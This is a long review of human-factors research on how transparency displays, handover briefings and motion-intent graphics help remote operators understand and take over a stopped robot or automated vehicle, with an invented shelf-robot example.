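# Transparency displays and handover briefings for operators taking over a robot

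## What an operator taking over a robot must understand, and how that is measured

Robots and automated vehicles do much of their work without anyone steering them, but sometimes they meet a situation their software cannot handle and a human operator has to step in. The operator is often in another building and may have been doing something else when the alert came. A *takeover* is the passage of control from the robot's automation to the operator. Operators have to understand the situation before they can act usefully, and designers have tried to help them do this faster with two kinds of aid. A transparency display shows what the robot is doing, why, and what should happen next, usually while the robot works. A handover briefing is a short account of the robot's situation, given to the operator at the takeover, which a language model may write.

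Designers intend transparency displays and handover briefings to produce understanding, so any claim that one of them works depends on measuring understanding. Much of the takeover literature has instead measured how quickly operators put a hand on the joystick, which is much easier.

### The remote operator's position

Much of that literature concerns cars with a driver at the wheel. A driver who has been reading messages still feels the car brake and hears the traffic, but a remote operator starts without those cues. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an operator who must "drop in" on a vehicle and build a mental model of the place from a video feed, which gives a limited view and only the depth cues available in a flat image.

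The remote operator often gets more time. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) derives the steps of a remote takeover from interviews with experts. The operator receives a notification, connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation. Once the vehicle has reached a safe state, the operator takes over, most likely while it is standing still. The operator chooses whether to drive it remotely or assist it while it drives itself, and the vehicle has to approve that choice. Later the operator hands control back and disconnects.

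Unlike a stopped car, which is mostly safe, a stopped humanoid may be unsafe because it may be holding something. In an invented case, the shelf robot, a humanoid is unloading a stockroom shelf where two flat boxes lie one on top of the other. Its vision software mistook the lower box for the upper one, so the hands gripped the lower box and pulled. The box was halfway out when the force on the arms passed a limit and the robot stopped. The upper box still lies on top, tilted, and the hands now carry part of the weight of both. The operator gets a camera view and an alert that the arms have hit their force limit.

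### What the operator needs to know

This operator lacks what is usually called *situation awareness*. Mutzenich and colleagues call the definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley the most cited. It has three levels: perceiving what matters in a scene, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. At the shelf, the operator must perceive that one box sticks out and another rests on it, comprehend that the robot pulled the wrong box, and project that both will probably tip out if the hands open.

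When Mutzenich and colleagues had ten people describe driving videos aloud, comprehension and prediction repeatedly overlapped in their descriptions. The researchers concluded that people combine these two levels rather than finish one before starting the other. This seems true of the shelf example too, since most people would see that a box was about to fall well before they could say why the robot had pulled it.

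For a takeover it helps to restate the levels as things the operator has to find out. One is the present state, including the parts that the camera shows badly, such as how much weight the hands are carrying. Another is the cause of the stop. The operator also needs the robot's next intended action, since a robot that resumes will carry on with something, and here it might pull again. And the operator needs to know what is unsafe to do. (The SAT model, a scheme for sorting the information on a display, builds on Endsley's levels in a similar way.)

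The cause of the failure deserves the most attention, because the remedy depends on it. An operator who thinks the grip slipped will open the hands to take a better hold, and the boxes will fall. One who thinks the box has snagged on the shelf will pull harder, with much the same result. Only an operator who knows that the robot mistook the order of the boxes has a reason to push the lower one back in and start with the other. The video is partly consistent with all three explanations. A display or briefing can add the most by explaining the cause and the robot's next intended action, because both are in the robot's software and can't be seen on camera.

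### First input and comprehension time

An ISO standard defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) point out that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first conscious input, usually detected as a steering movement or brake press past a small threshold. In a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues that the review cites, study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. The distributions also tend to have a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed around the mean will give some people too little time.

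Neither reading shows whether the driver understood anything. *Comprehension time* is the time from first seeing the robot's situation to understanding it correctly. The operator of the shelf robot can nudge an arm two seconds after connecting and still be thinking of the wrong box a minute later.

Even in cars, where the driver has a head start, drivers can make their first input long before they regain full control. Schwarz, in a paper on takeover requests, cites data showing that drivers returning from a high level of automation may need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to fully stabilise the vehicle. Louw (2017) found that takeover time was largely independent of the timing and quality of the driver's avoidance response. Starting the avoidance manoeuvre too late, given how the car was closing on the hazard, predicted a collision, but a long takeover time did not.

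*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers, who got each warning seven seconds before the car would have run into a collision ahead. The study used questionnaires and eye tracking to measure both situation awareness and *spare capacity* (what the driver is able to do minus what the task demands). Drivers with higher awareness responded sooner, above all in their reflexive reactions, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity. The awareness finding is limited evidence about comprehension, because part of the awareness score came from drivers rating themselves after the event.

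A response time on its own is nearly impossible to interpret. If a new display cuts the operator's response from 30 seconds to 15 but doubles the number of wrong diagnoses, it may only have led operators to stop looking earlier. Researchers have to report how many operators were right as well as how fast they responded, and preferably how long those who were wrong took to discover their mistake.

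### Measuring understanding

There is no agreed instrument for measuring what an operator taking over a robot understands. Military test programmes commonly require a system to maintain or improve situation awareness, but they have no single standard method for quantifying it (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*).

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation partway through, asks the operator what is there, what it means and what will happen next, and scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. At the shelf, the questions might be which box the hands are holding and what the robot will do if it resumes. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies of the technique's validity and of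 whether the freezes disturb the task. The results indicated that the interruptions were not intrusive.

Other objections have held up better. Mutzenich's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, repeats a criticism by de Winter and colleagues that SAGAT measures what people can recall, not what they were aware of. It also covers only what people are asked about, so a driver may keep track of the weather throughout and get no credit for it. Questions about a robot failure also risk helping the operator, since asking "which box lay on top?" more or less gives away the diagnosis.

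Mutzenich and colleagues tried to avoid the fixed questions by stopping each video and asking only "what is happening?" and "what will happen next?" These questions don't hint at what participants should have noticed, but the answers are hard to score. Mutzenich reports that one participant described 90% less than another after watching the same scenes, and some of that gap may come from differences in how people talk.

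When the cause of a failure is known, the experimenter can measure understanding more directly. They can time how long the operator takes to *locate* the fault (pointing to the wrongly chosen box) and then to *explain* it (stating that the robot misread the stacking order). These times can differ widely. A display that highlights the box, for example, might shorten the time to locate the fault but not the time to explain it. This method works well when the experimenter has staged the failure, but for failures from real deployments, someone must first establish the correct explanation.

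Researchers can also score operators' decisions instead of testing what they know. Mutzenich did this, and her results give a useful baseline for people building awareness from video without a briefing. She recruited 52 licensed drivers, but equipment and data storage faults left five without valid data. Each watched 60 silent clips filmed by a 360-degree camera on the roof of a parked car. They imagined that an automated vehicle had stopped there and pressed a key to choose whether it should go forward, left, right or in reverse. For half the clips they looked around by dragging the picture on a monitor with a mouse, and for the other half by turning their heads in a virtual-reality headset. Decisions took an average of 5.81 seconds on the monitor and 4.65 in the headset. The estimated chance of a correct decision was 92% on the monitor and 96% in the headset.

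These times are fast partly because of how the clips were chosen. The research team started with 90 and discarded 22 because the right answer was contentious, which left scenes that participants could judge by looking. Participants did not have to diagnose a fault inside the vehicle or carry out the manoeuvre. Even so, on the monitor a decision to reverse took about 49% longer than a decision to continue. The instructions reserved reversing for scenes with no other way out, so participants presumably had to rule out the alternatives first. Diagnosing the shelf robot also involves ruling out many possibilities, so about six seconds is probably best treated as a minimum for an operator at a monitor.

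Studies usually collect workload ratings alongside these measures, commonly with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate how demanding a task was on several scales, such as time pressure and physical effort. In Mutzenich's experiment the ratings did not differ significantly between the two displays, although people decided faster in the headset and some complained that turning round in it was uncomfortable. Such ratings are little evidence of whether the operator was right, but they matter more when one person looks after several machines. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, judged that one person could handle two off-road robots, based on how long operators took to acquire awareness and how long they spent intervening.

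### Trust, reliance and the cost of a wrong briefing

Extra information takes time to read and can also reduce situation awareness. In another of Mutzenich's experiments, people scored lower on situation awareness when the display included a rear-view feed. A briefing can also be false, and the outcome then depends heavily on how the operator uses it.

*Trust* is the operator's expectation that the robot or the briefing will be right, while *reliance* is acting on the briefing without establishing the facts independently. They often go together, but an operator who has to act before a box falls may rely on a briefing without trusting it much. Petersen (2019) describes drivers with too little trust, who either refuse to hand over the driving or hand it over and then watch the road so constantly that their other task suffers. Similarly, an operator with too little trust may read the briefing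 and then do the whole search anyway. The opposite error is to accept a false account, and *anchoring*, the habit of giving too much weight to the first account received, makes that more likely. An overall acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people accepted briefings that were wrong.

A rough sum shows how these costs trade off. It comes from no study, and the numbers are illustrative:

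$$\text{expected time} = \text{reading} + \text{checking} + p \times \text{time lost}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a briefing is wrong and the operator accepts it. Suppose the operator of the shelf robot would need 40 seconds to find the fault unaided. The briefing takes 6 seconds to read and 8 to check against the video. Accepting a wrong one costs 90 seconds, spent on the wrong remedy and then on starting again. The briefing breaks even when $14 + 90p = 40$, which gives $p \approx 0.29$. Once about 29% of briefings are wrong and accepted, it no longer saves any time.

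That makes briefings look more tolerant of error than they are, because the sum leaves out the time lost when the operator catches a wrong briefing and goes back to the 40-second search. If 40% of briefings are wrong and the check catches half of them, $p$ is only 0.2. But the expected time is 14 seconds, plus 18 for the errors the operator misses and 8 for the searches after the errors the operator catches. The total is 40 seconds, so the briefing already saves no time.

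By the same numbers, even a perfect check saves only 50 seconds per wrong briefing, because the operator searches for 40 seconds instead of losing 90, and the check takes 8 seconds every time. It therefore saves time overall only if more than 16% of briefings are wrong. An operator under pressure to be quick, with a briefing that is right nine times in ten, would be sensible to stop checking. The reason to check must then be the damage a wrong action could do, or the danger to anyone standing under the shelf.

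The result is most sensitive to the unaided search time. If the operator could find the fault alone in 14 seconds, a briefing that takes 14 seconds to read and check would not help, however accurate it was. Mutzenich's participants needed less than half that time. When a stopped vehicle is facing a closed gate, the operator should probably just look at the gate. Briefings may help when the cause is not visible in the picture and takes a long time to find.

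## The situation-awareness-based transparency model and its experiments

Cameras can't show an operator why a robot stopped if the cause is in its software, so someone has to decide which of the software's workings to display on the operator's screen. Much of the research on that decision uses the *SAT model* (situation-awareness-based agent transparency), which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). In this literature, an "agent" is any machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, so the term covers planning software as well as robots.

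*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) calls it a long-held principle of human-factors design that people should be able to observe an automated system's goals and activities directly. The later SAT model divides information about the system into levels that experimenters can add to a display one at a time.

### The three levels at the shelf

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including its chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is. Each level supports the corresponding level of situation awareness in Endsley's model. The original transparency model includes uncertainty in level 3, but several later experiments add it separately, almost as a fourth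 level.

For the shelf robot, a level 1 display might read "Holding upper box. Stopped at force limit. Next: pull again." Level 2 might add "Chose this box because nothing is resting on it", and level 3 might add "Box will clear the shelf in three seconds, 90% likely."

Much of that is false. The software has misidentified the lower box as the upper one, and a display of its reasoning will repeat the error. The display won't report the mistake, because the software has no record of it. The display could still be very useful, because an operator who reads "holding upper box" and then sees the robot's hands on the lower one has more or less found the fault.

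The level 3 line starts from the same mistaken premise, but it is harder to use in this way because the operator can't compare a forecast with the video until the robot has acted on it. The force reading should lower the 90%, but only if the software treats it as evidence about the boxes.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its expected outcome. This differs from Endsley's model, in which each level of awareness builds on the one below. Showing only those two levels seems reasonable when the operator is approving a plan. But in the shelf example, it would leave out level 2, the robot's reasons, which the operator needs most, and keep an incorrect forecast.

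Chen and colleagues also predicted that transparency would raise workload because operators would have more to read, though this would be partly offset where the machine works out a projection the operator would otherwise have to make. They thought transparency should lower trust when it reveals that an agent is unreliable. On their account, a good display leads people to accept more of the agent's correct recommendations and reject more of its wrong ones, so experimenters have to count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

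### Two-way transparency and Lyons's model

In the 2014 model, information passes only from the machine to the person. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, revised the model so that information passes in both directions throughout a mission. A change at one level now alters the others. A new plan brings new constraints and a new forecast, and if a forecast fails, the agent has to plan again. In their example, an imaginary vehicle driving to a road sign gets stuck in mud. Its position no longer matches its forecast, so it replaces its goal with getting out of the mud.

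The revision also lets the person influence the agent's decision. For example, if an agent reports that its plan accounts for three constraints, an operator who knows from another source that one no longer matters can tell the agent to drop it. The agent, in turn, has to keep track of the person's goals and which tasks each is responsible for.

Two-way transparency could make direct control unnecessary at the shelf. The operator would mark the tilted box on the video and tell the robot that it is the upper one. The robot would work out a new plan, perhaps pushing the lower box back in before reaching for the upper one, and show it for approval. This requires software that lets a person change the stacking order without changing everything else. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say that the revised model is most relevant to agents that can learn from human input or at least understand it. The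 revision is also supported mostly by argument so far. The experiments they review tested displays that informed the person, and they left a two-way version of one of those displays to a future study.

Lyons's 2013 model covers more than the SAT model. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) explains that Lyons wanted a robot to convey its purpose, its current task, how it analyses information and how it senses its surroundings. Lyons also wanted the robot to communicate what it understands about the human, such as who is responsible for which task and whether the person seems tired or overloaded. The SAT model mostly concerns the current decision, whereas much of what Lyons lists stays the same from one decision to the next, so an operator could learn it long before anything fails. For example, an operator who already knew that the robot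 judges stacking order from one camera image would suspect the boxes early. The division of responsibility also matters at a takeover, because it should always be clear who is moving the arms.

There is some evidence that teaching operators beforehand how a system works helps. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) used a simplified ship collision-avoidance task with a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. In their first experiment, explaining beforehand which features of the situation the aid used led people to follow it more and perform better. This doesn't settle whether the instructions would help when the machine has failed, because following an aid more often is different from catching its errors. But operators don't have to spend time during a takeover reading what they already learned in training.

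### Judging recommended plans

The best results for the full model come from IMPACT, a project in which software plans missions for a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, studied a simulated version of the task. The agent suggested which vehicles to send and by what routes, and college students decided which plans to use. They compared three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added projections and uncertainty. The information appeared as text, changes to the vehicle symbols on a map, and a pie chart.

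According to the summary by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, the students did best with the fullest display. They were better at accepting the agent's recommendations when it was right and rejecting them when it was wrong, and they did not take longer to respond or report a higher workload. This is close to an ideal result for a transparency display, and it is directly relevant to the problem of uncritical acceptance. But the fullest display added projections and uncertainty together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

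In a follow-up study, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) added projections and uncertainty in separate steps. The simplest display already included reasoning, the next added projections and the last added uncertainty. Performance was again highest with the fullest display, and workload again did not rise, but people responded more slowly as the display showed more information. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues attributed this to the extra reading.

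The display layout may explain why the two studies differ on speed. The follow-up put most of the transparency information in a separate area below the map, with text and sliding bars, so participants probably had to look away from the plan to read it. Bhaskara notes that an earlier report of the follow-up found lower usability ratings when the display included uncertainty. If people performed best with a display they found less usable, asking operators which display they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

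### Keeping track of a working robot

Participants in the Autonomous Squad Member project had less to do. The robot, a simulated mule, carries supplies for soldiers on foot and chooses its own route to a meeting point. Participants monitored what it was doing but did not approve or reject its plans, so these studies cannot measure uncritical acceptance of those plans.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The first group saw icons that turned from green to yellow to red to show the robot's condition, such as its battery and communications. The second also saw map regions marking shelling, radio jamming and difficult ground. The third saw all of this plus the robot's predicted condition at the end of its route, with the opacity of each region showing how certain the information was.

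On the questions that all three groups could answer from their displays, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed in a test on the combined scores, but no comparison on any individual question reached significance. There was no clear gain in accuracy and no significant difference in workload. The study did not use response time as an outcome. On one scale, trust rose over the session only in the middle group.

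Another question, which was close to a diagnosis, asked why the robot's resources had just dropped. Students who could see the map regions answered with 86% accuracy, and those who also saw projections and uncertainty answered with 79% accuracy. Projections of where the robot would end up evidently did not help students explain what had already happened to it.

In a later Squad Member study, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues summarise, every participant used four displays while also watching a virtual environment for threats. The first display showed level 1 information, the second added the robot's main motive, such as saving time, and the third added its predictions. The fourth put auras round some symbols to indicate uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better with the third display than with the second. Workload did not differ, and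 the summary gives no response times.

It's odd that comprehension improved when the predictions were added, because the second display already showed the robot's motive. The model's levels may not match Endsley's as closely as intended, and seeing what a robot expects may help people work out why it is acting. Mutzenich and colleagues found a similar overlap between comprehension and prediction when people described driving videos. Display condition had small effects, though, accounting for about 6% of the variance in comprehension scores.

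Displaying uncertainty information had no measurable effect here, although it was associated with the best performance in the IMPACT follow-up. The tasks may explain the difference, because operators can use this information when deciding whether to accept a plan but have little use for it when they are only watching a robot.

### Giving a reason, and giving too much

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) isolates the effect of giving a reason better than the other studies do. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated town. Software called RoboLeader suggested a change of route 18 times over three missions, and six of the suggestions were wrong. Text messages from a commander reported which hazards were real and which had cleared, so participants could find out when a suggestion was wrong. They also had to look out for threats around the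 convoy and answer questions about the situation.

The first experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group received only the suggestion. Another also received a short reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the last received the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour. These were the average results:

| Message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Decision time | Trust score (12 to 84) |
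|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.6 s | 58.6 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 7.5 s | 54.4 |
| With reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 8.1 s | 61.6 |

A couple of words of explanation reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by about two thirds. Decision time, workload and the number of good suggestions rejected did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Of the eight people who accepted every wrong suggestion, six had received no explanations. The effect on overall scores looks smaller, with 15.7 correct decisions out of 18 for the group given explanations and 14.1 for the group without them, but accepting every suggestion would have scored 12.

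The reason probably helped because people could check it. Someone who reads "dense fog" can look for fog in the commander's messages, but with only a suggestion, they wouldn't know what to look for. At the shelf, an operator could likewise check "Holding upper box" against the video.

Adding the age of the information undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues suggest that people found it ambiguous. Age seems useful to an operator because old reports are less reliable, but it is hard to say what a six-hour-old report of fog implies about the road now. Unable to interpret the age, participants seem to have relied on the machine's advice instead.

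Trust scores were lowest in the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions. Wright's team had predicted the opposite, but the result fits the 2014 model, since people who can see why an agent recommends something should trust it less if it is wrong a third of the time. The result also makes it less clear that the increases in trust in the other studies were a benefit. In IMPACT, decisions improved as well. In the Squad Member studies, participants never had to reject anything, so it is impossible to tell whether they trusted the robot too much.

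People made better decisions when given the reason, but their scores on the questions about general comprehension of the situation did not improve significantly. Evaluating a takeover display with awareness questions alone could therefore miss an improvement in decisions.

In the second experiment, participants saw information about the suggested route as well as the original one. With this extra information, they benefited little from the agent's reasons. Showing the age of the information was again associated with worse performance, and now also with faster decisions. Personality mattered more than in the first experiment. When the agent gave reasons, people whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency to complacency did better than those whose answers suggested a high one.

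A reason was therefore most useful when people knew least about the alternatives, which is the position of an operator who has just connected to an unfamiliar robot. This comparison is only suggestive because it is between two separate experiments.

### The effect on time

The study most relevant to comprehension time comes from shipping. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 navigators, who resemble the eventual users more than most students do. The navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

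More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful about using such displays when time is critical. The task was to interpret the system's output, so the results don't show whether navigators would accept that output uncritically.

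The navigators were slower to understand what the system had decided and planned, which is level 1 information. Presumably the reasons drew attention away from the plan. If so, a layout that puts the plan before the reasons might recover some of the time, although that also depends on when the information arrives.

Complex traffic reduced the navigators' situation awareness, increased their workload and slowed their comprehension at every level of transparency. With more transparency, however, they still understood the system's reasoning well in complex traffic. Showing the system's reasons therefore seems most useful in the situations that are hardest to interpret, where people are already slow.

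Across these experiments, a transparent display usually made people more accurate but not faster. Response time stayed level in the first IMPACT study and the first RoboLeader experiment, and rose in the IMPACT follow-up. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also cite a study by Helldin and colleagues (2014), in which people classified targets more accurately when they could see how reliable the sensors were, but took longer to decide and reported more workload. People decided faster only in the second RoboLeader experiment, where they also performed worse. At first sight, these results are discouraging for a designer who hopes to shorten takeovers.

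Reviews of the field cover few studies. Bhaskara reviewed five in 2017 and concluded that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding further information sometimes reduced it. Response time and workload did not seem to change. The results on trust conflicted, and she found no clear answer on how much or what kind of information to show. Jessie Chen, the first author of the SAT model, co-authored nearly all the studies in that review, so independent work such as the navigator experiment is especially useful as evidence. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a later systematic review, but it still covers only 17 articles.

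The results are also hard to combine because the studies used the same labels for different designs. "Level 2" was a short phrase in the RoboLeader messages, a set of map regions in the first Squad Member study and a single motive in the second. A finding that level 2 information helps, or fails to, may therefore apply only to the design tested. Most of the experiments also added the levels in order. Chen and colleagues proposed skipping level 2 for urgent decisions, but none of the IMPACT, Squad Member or RoboLeader studies tested levels 1 and 3 without it.

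### From approving a plan to taking over a failed robot

The participants in these experiments were mostly judging the output of a machine that was still working, and some had plenty of time. In the RoboLeader experiments, they had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and the simulation then paused until they decided. They could read an extra line without setting back the mission, which isn't true of an operator whose robot is holding two boxes at an angle. Scali and Macredie argue in *Shared Mental Models as A Way of Managing Transparency* that transparency has limits in changing environments, because people and machines can only take in and communicate so much. It is a position paper, but the experiments do little to contradict it.

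Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023) describes remote operators who would monitor and assist autonomous ships and take over when necessary. The experiment with navigators, however, tested how well they understood a collision-avoidance system that was working properly.

The slower responses may also be less discouraging than they look, because people in these studies had the plan in front of them from the start and did not have to find out why a machine had stopped. In terms of the rough sum in the previous section, the experiments measured the time spent reading and checking, but they provide almost no evidence about the search that a good display might replace. If five seconds of extra reading saved the shelf operator 30 seconds of looking for the fault, the takeover would be 25 seconds shorter, even though the same display would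 slow someone approving a plan.

By the same reasoning, the gains in accuracy don't prove that a transparency display would help with a failure. The RoboLeader experiment comes closest to that case, because RoboLeader's suggestions were sometimes wrong and the operator had an independent source to check them against. But that operator could read the contradiction in the commander's text messages. At the shelf, the operator has to notice in a video image which box the hands are on, and the upper box may partly hide the lower one.

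This evidence tentatively suggests that a takeover display should show the robot's interpretation of the objects it is handling, in a few words and close to the relevant part of the camera image. It should leave out details that the operator can't check or interpret quickly. Forecasts from software that has just failed are especially suspect. All of this assumes that the software contains a label such as "upper box" that the display can show. Conventional planning software usually does, but a neural network that turns camera images directly into arm movements may not.

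## Showing where the robot means to move

A robot's *intent* is what it is about to do, from its next movement to its current subgoal. The next movement is usually the easiest part to display, because conventional robot software plans it in full before the motors start. A program called a motion planner searches for a path from the robot's current position to its goal, avoiding known obstacles, and sends that path to the motor controllers. A display only has to draw the path, unless the robot runs on a neural network that doesn't plan one.

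For the shelf robot, the drawing might be a pair of translucent arms sliding backwards out of the shelf with a box between them. An operator who sees it knows that the robot will pull again if it resumes. But researchers have mostly tested such drawings on people in the same room as a robot, who mainly needed to keep out of its way.

### From planner to picture

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, describe the steps from planning a robot arm's motion to displaying it. Their planner, a common package called MoveIt, produces a *trajectory*, a list of joint angles with a time stamp on each entry. The display software combines the angles with a model of the arm to calculate where every part will be at each moment. For a robot on wheels, the list is simpler, a series of positions and headings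 on the floor.

Those positions are in the robot's own coordinates, measured from its base, for example. A headset or camera has different coordinates, so the software has to convert each point:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{view}} = R\,\mathbf{p}_{\text{robot}} + \mathbf{t}$$

Here $R$ is the rotation and $\mathbf{t}$ the shift between the two sets of coordinates. Drawing on video also requires flattening the point onto the image. A point $X$ metres to the right of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres in front of the camera appears $fX/Z$ pixels to the right of the image centre, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Every point along one line of sight lands on the same pixel, so the operator may be unable to tell whether a drawn hand will pass in front of a box or go into it. A headset that shows each eye a slightly different picture restores some of the lost depth information.

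The hard part is finding $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$. Rosen's team had the wearer do it by hand, dragging a life-size virtual robot shown in the headset until it lined up with the real one. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, automated the step for a robot dog. The robot and the headset both detected the same printed marker, which gave a rough alignment, and software then kept refining it by fitting the headset's map of the room to the robot's laser scans.

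A remote operator's display can be simpler. If the camera is fixed to the robot, engineers can measure its position once, and the joint sensors track any movement of the neck. A camera elsewhere in the stockroom would need its own alignment.

### What each drawing conveys

Rosen and colleagues first tried an animated ghost arm that played the planned motion in a loop. It showed the whole movement, but users had to watch it several times to inspect it all. Drawing the arm in every position at once cluttered the view and overloaded the headset's processor. A line tracing the gripper's path took little processing to draw but omitted the elbow, which can also hit things. The team settled on a sparse trail of ghost arms, shaded from light to dark to show the direction of travel.

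*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) presents several cues for showing where a drone will fly. One marks the planned route with floating waypoints, each with timers for the drone's arrival and departure. Another is an arrow that shows only the movement just ahead. NYU Tandon's account, *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, describes a phone app for people near mobile robots. The app shows a pin at the robot's destination and a moving copy of the robot with a buffer zone around it.

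| Drawing | Direction | Timing | Space the robot will occupy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin at the goal | End point only | None | Roughly where it will stop |
| Line or arrows | Yes | None unless labelled | Centre line, unless drawn as wide as the robot |
| Waypoints with timers | Yes | Arrival and departure at each point | Little |
| Animated ghost | Yes | Yes, if played at real speed | All of it, one moment at a time |
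| Trail of ghosts | Yes, with shading | Little | Most of it, with gaps between copies |
| Light projected on the floor | Yes | Possible if the light moves | Floor area only |

People near a robot can see its planned path projected on the floor without wearing or holding anything. Rosen and colleagues point out that projectors are expensive to install and need controlled lighting, and that objects can block the light. A remote operator gains little from the projection, since software can draw the same path on the video even when the camera isn't pointing at the right patch of floor.

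At the shelf, where the robot will move matters far more than when. A line from the gripper would show the hands moving back 30 centimetres. A trail of ghosts would also show the elbows and, if the designer included it, the box. But the ghosts would carry only one box, because the planner has only one on record, while the real hands are supporting part of the weight of two.

### Experiments with people near the robot

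Szafir, who co-authored the drone study, describes the experiment more fully in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* (2019). Sixty people, twelve per condition, collected materials from workstations that a drone was also using. The drone had priority, so anyone who failed to predict where it was going lost time to interruptions. Everyone wore a headset. One group saw no graphics but knew that the front of the drone always pointed in its direction of flight. The other four groups each saw one type of display: the waypoints, the arrow, graphics that gave the drone a human-like gaze, or a small map of where the drone was.

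People who saw the waypoints, the arrow or the gaze lost significantly less time than the group without graphics, but people who saw the map did not. Their ratings of how well each display helped them understand the drone's movements followed the same order, with 6.96 out of 7 for the waypoints, 6.67 for the arrow, 5.83 for the gaze and 4.21 for the map. The map showed only the drone's present position, so the benefit of the other displays seems to have come from showing where the drone would go. A remote operator's screen will often include a map like this one, but the result suggests that it is a poor substitute for a drawn path.

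Rosen and colleagues set a task closer to an operator's, because people had to judge whether a plan was safe. Each of 32 participants saw 14 prerecorded motions of a robot arm over a table of blocks, half of which would end in a collision, and decided whether the arm would hit anything. They did this in three ways. With a headset, they saw the trail of ghost arms over the real table and could walk around it. At a monitor, they saw the same trail with a 3D scan of the table and turned the view with a keyboard and mouse. Without a drawing, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

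Participants were right 76% of the time with the headset, 66% at the monitor and 60% with no drawing. Guessing would have given 50%. A judgement took 12.0 seconds on average with the headset and 19.4 at the monitor. The headset was significantly better than both alternatives.

A remote operator, though, usually has a monitor. In this study the monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm move with no drawing, even though participants always did that condition first and so had practised by the time they used the monitor. Many of them found it awkward to turn the view with a mouse. Live video with a path drawn on it might work better than a scan, or it might work worse because the operator can't see behind the blocks. A virtual-reality headset would let a remote operator look around a scan more naturally, but Rosen and colleagues say earlier comparisons of such headsets with desktop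 screens gave conflicting results.

Even with the best display, people misjudged about a quarter of the motions. They were novices, and the researchers had stacked the blocks so that no single viewpoint showed them all. Still, that error rate is high for someone deciding whether to let an arm move, so it would be unwise to treat an operator's approval of a drawn path as a safety check on its own.

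Qu and colleagues tested whether it matters where a robot's path is displayed. Thirty people shared a cluttered room with a robot dog, which went ahead to find the tables where they had to work. Fifteen wore augmented-reality glasses that showed the dog's route as arrows on the floor, reaching 4.5 metres ahead, with a small map in the corner of the view. The other fifteen had the same information on a phone map. A researcher steered the dog along the same route on the same timetable for everyone. The team paused the task three times to ask participants about the robot and the surroundings, with questions at each of Endsley's levels.

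The glasses helped people perceive the robot, but the individual questions showed a clear difference only at the first freeze, when 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the dog was relative to them, compared with seven of the 15 with phones. The glasses did not help people understand what the dog was doing, predict where it would go, or notice hazards such as a remote-control car crossing their path. Eye tracking suggests that the hazards got no more attention because people with glasses spent the time they would have spent on the map looking at the graphics on the floor.

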